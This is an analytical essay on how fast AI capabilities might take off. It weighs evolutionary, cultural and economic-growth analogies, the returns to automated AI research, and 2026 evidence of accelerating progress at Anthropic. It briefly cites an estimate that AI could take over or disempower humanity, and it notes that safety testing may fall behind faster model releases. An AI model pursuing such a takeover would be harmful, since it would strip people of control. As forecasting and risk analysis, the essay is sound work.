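During the 2021 debate, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, summarised the argument from evolution. He said that evolution was gradually improving our ancestors' brains when they suddenly went from sorting bananas to building spaceships. AI may reach a similar point, and the change could be much more abrupt because computers are faster than evolution.

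*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* relies on a more careful version of this argument. Humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees. If human intelligence required only a bigger brain, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner, since organ size can evolve quickly. So most of the difference probably lies in how the brain works. The fossil record also shows no sign that improvements became much harder to find. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.

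Yudkowsky also found a clue in the human brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 percent. If more thinking were of little use, evolution would favor saving the energy, and the brain would shrink. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient, so better brain design must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky admits that this reveals very little about how large the returns were. He infers only that they did not fall off sharply, which he sees as a reason to expect large gains when researchers, or AI itself, improve the design of AI.

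AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction, not for the things humans are good at, and it is unclear that humans were disproportionately better at surviving and reproducing than earlier hominids were. If evolution had selected for science and engineering, it might well have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were somewhat worse engineers than we are. AI developers work directly towards useful abilities, so they should pass through more of the intermediate stages, and the leap from chimpanzees to humans may be a poor guide to AI progress.

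The group would take the argument more seriously if research showed that individual humans are radically better than apes at specific kinds of thinking, that evolution was at least indirectly selecting for those kinds of thinking, and that they explain human success better than the ability to share discoveries does.

A related argument is that a modest increase in brain size had large effects, so more computing hardware might do the same for AI. AI Impacts answers that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they reached any given level of capability. Developers have in fact expanded their hardware enormously, so a jump would require the returns on hardware to rise suddenly.

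Greenblatt considers such a rise plausible but unlikely. He estimates that ten times as much effective compute currently improves language models by about one standard deviation of human ability, enough to take an average person to the top sixth. Making a human brain ten times larger might add about four standard deviations of IQ, enough to take an average person to the top 1 in 30,000, if one could solve the problems the extra size would cause. If AI's returns rose to that level around the time of AGI, AI could pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks.

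### Brains or culture

Tallinn summarized the gradualist reply as saying that human brains merely crossed a threshold that let people accumulate culture, and that culture built the spaceships. Modern humans lived as hunters for most of their existence, and farming and industry then arrived without any comparable change in the brain. A person raised without language, tools or teachers would not invent nuclear weapons, however good their brain.

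Christiano gave a related explanation of why the change looks sudden. He guessed that humans were just intelligent enough to transform the world over a few hundred thousand years, roughly the time evolution was taking to improve their minds noticeably. If an earlier species had been able to do it in that time, it would have done so before humans appeared. If humans had needed much longer, a more intelligent successor would have done it first. The species that transforms the world will therefore tend to be one that has only just become capable of it, even if intelligence improved smoothly.

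Yudkowsky takes the cultural explanation seriously in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The more one credits writing or the size of the human population, the less one can credit individual brains. If the great gain came from learning to pass on knowledge, it may be possible only once. But he doubts that one can separate the causes so neatly. Even if chimpanzees had technology to transfer skills directly between their brains, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Humans may also have only begun to exploit communication. They cannot copy a complete skill from one mind to another or make thousands of copies of their best scientist, but AI systems might do both.

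How much this helps the case for a jump depends on how AI acquires human culture. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and the models have learned more from it as they have grown, which suggests that AI is absorbing human culture gradually. A reader of the 2021 debate thought that culture could still produce a leap. The world contains more advice than ever on how to think well, but most of it is useless. On this view, once a model became able to pick out the useful advice, it could use that advice to learn better from everything else.

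Tallinn thought it would help to ask how long AGI will depend on human culture. If the answer is a decade or more, the world should change at a pace that people can at least follow. If AGI can quickly work things out for itself from physics, there may be no period when people can follow the changes.

### Past changes in the growth rate of the economy

The economist Robin Hanson bases his forecast on a third set of cases, past increases in the growth rate of the world economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits a model to estimates of world economic output over the past two million years. In the model, the economy grows at a steady rate for a very long time and then switches to a much faster one.

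| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings during the mode | Times faster than the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 140 |

The first row tracks the largest animal brains rather than economic output, and Hanson includes it only for comparison. In the model, the economy is approaching the 6.3-year doubling time in the last row. The actual doubling time when he wrote was about 15 years, because the shift from farming to industry has been slow.

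If the next growth mode is faster by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This range, which Hanson calls remarkably precise, is narrow because of the model he chose. A simpler model, which adds four growth curves together, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but gives possible doubling times from about three weeks to four years. In a later abstract, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

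*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, predicts a doubling time of a week to a month. It bases this on dividing today's 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250, but that gives three weeks to three months. Starting from the 6.3 years in his model gives about nine days to five weeks, which is much closer to the published range.

The timing is less certain than the speed. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should already have begun, in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many as brain growth did, the next mode should begin in 2072. Hanson also refitted his models using only data up to 1900. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

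By 1900 industry was already spreading, so this doesn't test whether the method can foresee a new mode. A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700 who knew only the first two speed-ups, of about 150 and 250 times. Dividing the farming economy's doubling time of 909 years by those factors gives a predicted doubling time of 4 to 6 years for the next mode. The industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. The forecast would therefore have been about three times too fast, but far closer than assuming that growth would continue at the farming rate.

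Hanson's count also implies a rate. IEEE Spectrum gives nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, which makes two switches in 26 doublings, or one in 13. At 15 years per doubling, the chance of a switch in a decade is about 5 percent, although two cases are compatible with anything from about 0.6 to 17 percent. Counting by years instead, two switches in two million years gives a chance of 0.001 percent per decade. Hanson has good reason to prefer doublings, because a larger economy produces more attempts at innovation, but the choice changes the answer by a factor of about 5,000.

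The data are weak too. *Testing My Growth Model*, a blog post by Hanson, calls the evidence on the animal, forager and early farming eras pretty poor. *A note on historical economic growth*, by Karnofsky, points out that today's fast growth could come from continuous acceleration instead of a new growth mode. Hanson had tested a simple version of that idea, a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10 percent and predicted infinite output in 2004. Better versions exist, but a commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubted that elaborate mathematics is any more informative than an informal argument with such poor data.

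Even so, these transitions count against the argument that a system with many parts should progress smoothly. IEEE Spectrum applies the argument to the world economy, which has more parts than anything else people have made and so should grow the most smoothly. Yet its growth rate has twice risen at least 60-fold.

Hanson thinks the next innovation to do this will probably be a machine that can replace human workers, because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Factories would only need to make these machines faster and more cheaply than families can raise new workers. The machines would not need to be more intelligent than people or to improve themselves. If the switch were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and two years later it might have grown a million-fold. The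 whole economy would accelerate very rapidly, whereas Yudkowsky expects a single leap by one project.

### Choosing between reference classes

Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Hanson compares advanced AI to farming and industry. A commenter on the forum LessWrong compared it to prophecies of a new world, which by the commenter's count have never come true. If Yudkowsky had to choose a reference class, he would pick the origin of life and the point at which human design began to outpace evolution, two occasions when a new process began to create complex things.

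| Reference class | Past cases | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in technology | 14 large robust leaps in 38 trends | About a 1% chance of a large leap in a decade |
| New growth modes of the economy | 2, or 4 with animal brains and the first humans | An economy that doubles in weeks, perhaps this century |
| New processes that create complex things | 2 | Change far beyond past trends, at no particular rate or date |
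| Prophecies of a new world | Many, none of them fulfilled | Nothing unusual |

Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled the cases they chose. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* concludes that it is better to reason about causes and accept vague predictions than to get a precise one from a doubtful analogy. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never treated his growth modes as the end of the discussion. He objected that Yudkowsky's argument rests on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", that nobody has tested much on familiar cases. Such terms are easy to invent, and he wanted people to show that they work where data are plentiful before applying them to the distant future.

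The first two rows of the table concern different events, so they conflict less than they appear to. Large leaps in single technologies could remain rare even if the whole economy switched to a much faster rate of growth.

Yudkowsky's more specific objection to extending old trends comes from economics. Economists once observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the US Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the relationship changed. The economist Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that a pattern may not survive a change in the behaviour that produced it.

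*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* applies this to computer chips, whose performance had doubled about every eighteen months under human engineers. If those engineers could think a million times faster, it would be strange to expect the next doubling to take another eighteen months. The discontinuities AI Impacts found all come from technologies that people developed at human speed. Lucas's argument is only a weak reason to distrust the historical rate while people still do most AI research, but it becomes a strong one if AI systems take over that research.

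## Acceleration from AI doing AI research

Many people who expect a fast takeoff do not expect it to come from a leap. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the route that many people in AI safety now have in mind, in which each step can be small. Within a few years, AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, the better systems do that work faster, and the loop soon produces AI far more capable than any person.

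This is a second reason to discount the historical count, and it doesn't depend on intelligence being unlike other technologies.

### Why most feedback loops stay small

AI Impacts considered this argument in its 2018 review. Human brains have improved many things but hardly themselves, whereas AI could work directly on improving AI. This feedback loop could start well before anyone regarded AI as human-level in general, because the systems would only need to be good at developing AI.

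The group replied with a different kind of base rate: positive feedback loops are common, but they very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. The mere fact that AI can help improve AI is therefore a weak reason to expect an explosion.

The reply is sensible, but the group published no count of feedback loops to support "very rarely". Computer chips are one case that fits. Engineers have used computers to design better chips for decades, yet for most of that time performance doubled at a fairly steady pace. Computers did only part of the work, and each improvement was harder to find than the last.

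AI Impacts said the argument could become strong if someone found a good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth. By late 2026 there was some evidence of both kinds.

### From speed to years of progress

A simple conversion connects a speed-up to the historical thresholds. If a technology improves at s times its old speed for t years, it makes s × t years of progress at the old rate. The old trend would have delivered t of those years anyway, so

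lead over the old trend = (s − 1) × t

| Speed compared with the old trend | Lead after one year | Time to a ten-year lead | Lead added by each release, if releases are two months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 10 years | 2 months |
| 5 times | 4 years | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| 10 times | 9 years | 13 months | 18 months |
| 61 times | 60 years | 2 months | 10 years |

The historical count would miss most fast takeoffs, as the last column shows, because a discontinuity has to arrive in one advance. At ten times the old speed, AI gets ten years ahead of its trend in about 13 months, but no single release adds more than a year and a half. Progress would have to run at 61 times the old speed for one release to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

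The formula assumes a constant speed, but in a feedback loop the speed rises. If progress starts at twice the old speed and the speed then doubles every year, a ten-year lead takes about 2.4 years.

The conversion also shows how Google DeepMind can plan for both smooth progress and a runaway loop, since the company assumes that progress is smooth relative to inputs, not to time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats it as plausible that automated research will start such a loop, in which AI systems become more numerous and more efficient, and so do still more research.

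That kind of smoothness gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a safety team needs six months to study one generation of models, and a new generation used to arrive once a year. If progress becomes ten times faster, five generations arrive in those six months. Each is only a modest step beyond the last, but the team can no longer finish testing its methods on one before the next arrives. The company's response is that AI systems may have to do more of the safety work.

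### When a loop sustains itself

AI that speeds up research does not necessarily start an explosion, because research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. The outcome depends on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times that software improvements double the supply of automated research labour when the total amount of research done so far doubles. With computing hardware and human staff held fixed, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

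r > 1

If r is above 1, each doubling of research improves AI more than enough to supply the next doubling. If r is below 1, each round of improvement adds less research capacity than the next round requires, and progress slows unless someone adds more people or hardware.

Tadepalli argues that acceleration depends on the smaller of two returns. One is for efficiency, the amount of research that AI does with a given amount of computation. The other is for capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same hardware over more tasks without increasing the supply of automated labour.

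For efficiency, he estimates that the AI work one can get from a given amount of computation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale the ratio of the two growth rates is

0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

For capability, he starts from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He combines these with the spread of task lengths in METR's task set and calculates that each doubling of the length AI can complete automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

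| Type of returns | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations with returns above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The simulations draw each input at random from a range that covers the published estimates. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of them, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability that one will happen. The figure depends heavily on the range he chose for efficiency progress, on which the sources differ by a factor of more than ten. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

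The model also leaves out factors that could change the answer in either direction. Researchers need computation to run experiments, and a shortage could stop a loop that the model allows. On the other hand, in the model, AI never takes over research completely, and AI with better research judgment than any human doesn't count as a new capability.

Even a loop that sustains itself may be slow. In the model, once the loop dominates, each doubling of total research multiplies the growth rate of the technology by 2^(r − 1). With r at 1.07, the growth rate rises by only 5 percent per doubling. If the first doubling took a year and each later one were shorter by the same proportion, the infinite series of doublings would take 21 years. With r at 2, it would take two years. A fast takeoff therefore needs r well above 1, or a loop that is moving very quickly by the time people drop out of it. The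 49 percent includes many explosions that would not be fast takeoffs.

Other estimates of the returns to software research are inconclusive. The ones Tadepalli collects have central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models.

### Anthropic at twice its old speed

The best evidence that a loop has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3.

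The public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By the conversion formula, a year at that speed puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, less than a tenth of the smallest discontinuity in the historical count. A ten-year lead would take eleven years to build up at the same speed.

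The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, and nobody knows how closely they track real-world usefulness.

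Readers can't check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access and free use of models. The lack of payment makes METR's judgment more credible, but readers still have to take it on trust.

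Progress can also speed up because of a new technique rather than a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A feedback loop should keep increasing the speed of progress, rather than raising it once as a new technique does.

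A single jump can also look like an acceleration at first. If AI is a year ahead of its trend after twelve months, it may have jumped by a year at once or improved at double speed throughout. Another year of data would distinguish the two, because the lead stays at one year after a jump but grows to two if the double speed continues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a jump at Claude Mythos with no change in speed before or after. He argues that this explanation no longer fits the data once the company's unreleased models are included. The case for acceleration therefore depends partly on systems that outsiders cannot test.

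### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Counting only 80 percent of the 0.9 in extra speed gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from the assessment.

To speed up the whole of AI progress by that much, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much more for a doubling. Capability depends on both algorithms and the computation used in training. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, so in a simple model

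speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computation for experiments)

If computation stays fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so doing research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive, and Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve times.

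These figures can support arguments for or against a sudden jump. A tenfold gain in labour would be very large, and Cotra calculates that if it keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But if ten times the labour only doubles the overall speed, something other than labour is already limiting progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the 80 percent is too high for a related reason. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

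labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

Doubling the speed takes 3.5 times the labour if computation stays the same, but only twice the labour if computation doubles as well. A company whose researchers suddenly get much more done has a strong incentive to buy them more computation for experiments, and allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This does not answer the objection, because computation for experiments is a separate input.

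The dispute matters for the loop because a software explosion requires research to keep speeding up on fixed hardware. If Anthropic had to buy much more hardware to reach double speed, the speed-up would not continue on fixed hardware, though the company could keep accelerating for as long as it could keep buying more.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. Better AI has added much more research labour than he expected. The speed-up also rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, on which extra labour would achieve almost nothing without more computation for experiments. A milder bottleneck, which he had always thought more plausible, could still appear later.

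He adds that anyone who doubts AI's contribution still has to explain the faster progress. If research has become more productive, such as through reinforcement learning, that also strengthens a future feedback loop. Tadepalli's explanation supports the case for an explosion less, because buying more computation raises neither AI's contribution nor the returns to research.

### Forecasts after the assessment

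The speed-up surprised even people who had long expected one. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project had updated their model less than three months earlier, and its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

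They then revised their forecasts sharply. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given a 50 percent chance that before 2029 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. All of them now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

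Several rough methods gave similar dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives the middle or end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. All three methods use recent data from the same company, so a temporary burst of progress there would bring all the dates forward together. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also tried to explain why the old model failed, but they describe that attempt as highly preliminary.

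Paul Christiano, for years the best-known gradualist, now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development. In *Paul Christiano*, a November interview, Patel (2026) describes superintelligence as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano puts the risk that AI will take over or disempower humanity in that time closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

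He could give these numbers and still be a gradualist, because the rapid intelligence explosion he describes can consist of small steps that AI workers take very quickly. His earlier estimate of 10 to 20 percent was for a different question, the chance of Yudkowsky's kind of abrupt takeoff, so these numbers are not an update to it.

Others remain doubtful. In September, before METR's assessment appeared, the technologist Ramez Naam argued in a guest post that no intelligence explosion was imminent. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) discusses Naam's post. Smith himself has come to doubt that debates about AI safety should centre on an explosion.

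Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50 percent. They agreed that this was not a huge difference (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's odds are 1 to 4 and Kokotajlo's are slightly better than even, so they differ by a factor of a little over four. A 20 percent chance within about two years is now the sceptical position among people who work on the question.

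### Which base rate fits a loop

None of this is much evidence for a single leap. Anthropic's models would be about as likely to be improving twice as fast whether large leaps are rare or common, so the likelihood ratio for a leap should be close to 1.

The assessment does affect the prior in another way, because a calendar year now contains more research. The historical rate of 0.1 percent a year may hold only while people do the research. If the rate is per year of progress at the old speed, a decade at double speed contains 20 such years and has a 2 percent chance of a large leap. A decade at ten times the old speed contains 100 such years and has a chance of about 10 percent. But by the end of that decade, small steps alone would have put AI 90 years ahead of its old trend, so a large leap would not be the main concern.

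Automating research might also make progress less smooth. Progress in a crowded field is steady partly because many people try different things. If thousands of copies of one model replaced them, the copies might make the same discoveries and the same mistakes. In the earlier formula for 100 streams of research, raising the correlation between streams from 0.2 to 0.5 makes average progress about 50% more variable. This is a reason to widen the estimate for leaps, but it is unclear by how much, because no one knows how similar the copies' work would be.

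The count of past discontinuities is the wrong base rate for the feedback loop in which AI does AI research. AI Impacts proposed using positive feedback loops in general as the reference class. That class contains the right kind of process, but nobody has counted its members, and it would be hard to decide what belongs in it because almost any industry that uses its own products has a weak loop. Estimates of the returns to research in other fields are a little more useful, but returns above 1 lead to an explosion only where the product does the research, which isn't the case for ships, for example.

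Hanson's growth modes are the closest match, because he counted accelerations instead of leaps. His two switches in 26 doublings of the world economy imply a chance of about 1 percent in any two years. Raising that to Erdil's 20 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 25, and raising it to 50 percent takes 99. Ratios that large are easier to defend here than for most arguments about a jump, because very few technologies do a large part of the research on their own successors. But two switches are very little evidence for a base rate, and a switch in the growth of the world economy differs from an explosion in AI software.

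A forecaster will probably learn more by measuring the feedback loop than by looking for a better reference class. If Anthropic's speed stays near twice the old rate, its lead will grow by about a year every year, and a fast takeoff will need another cause. If the speed keeps rising while computation for experiments grows no faster than before, that would be good evidence that the returns are above 1.
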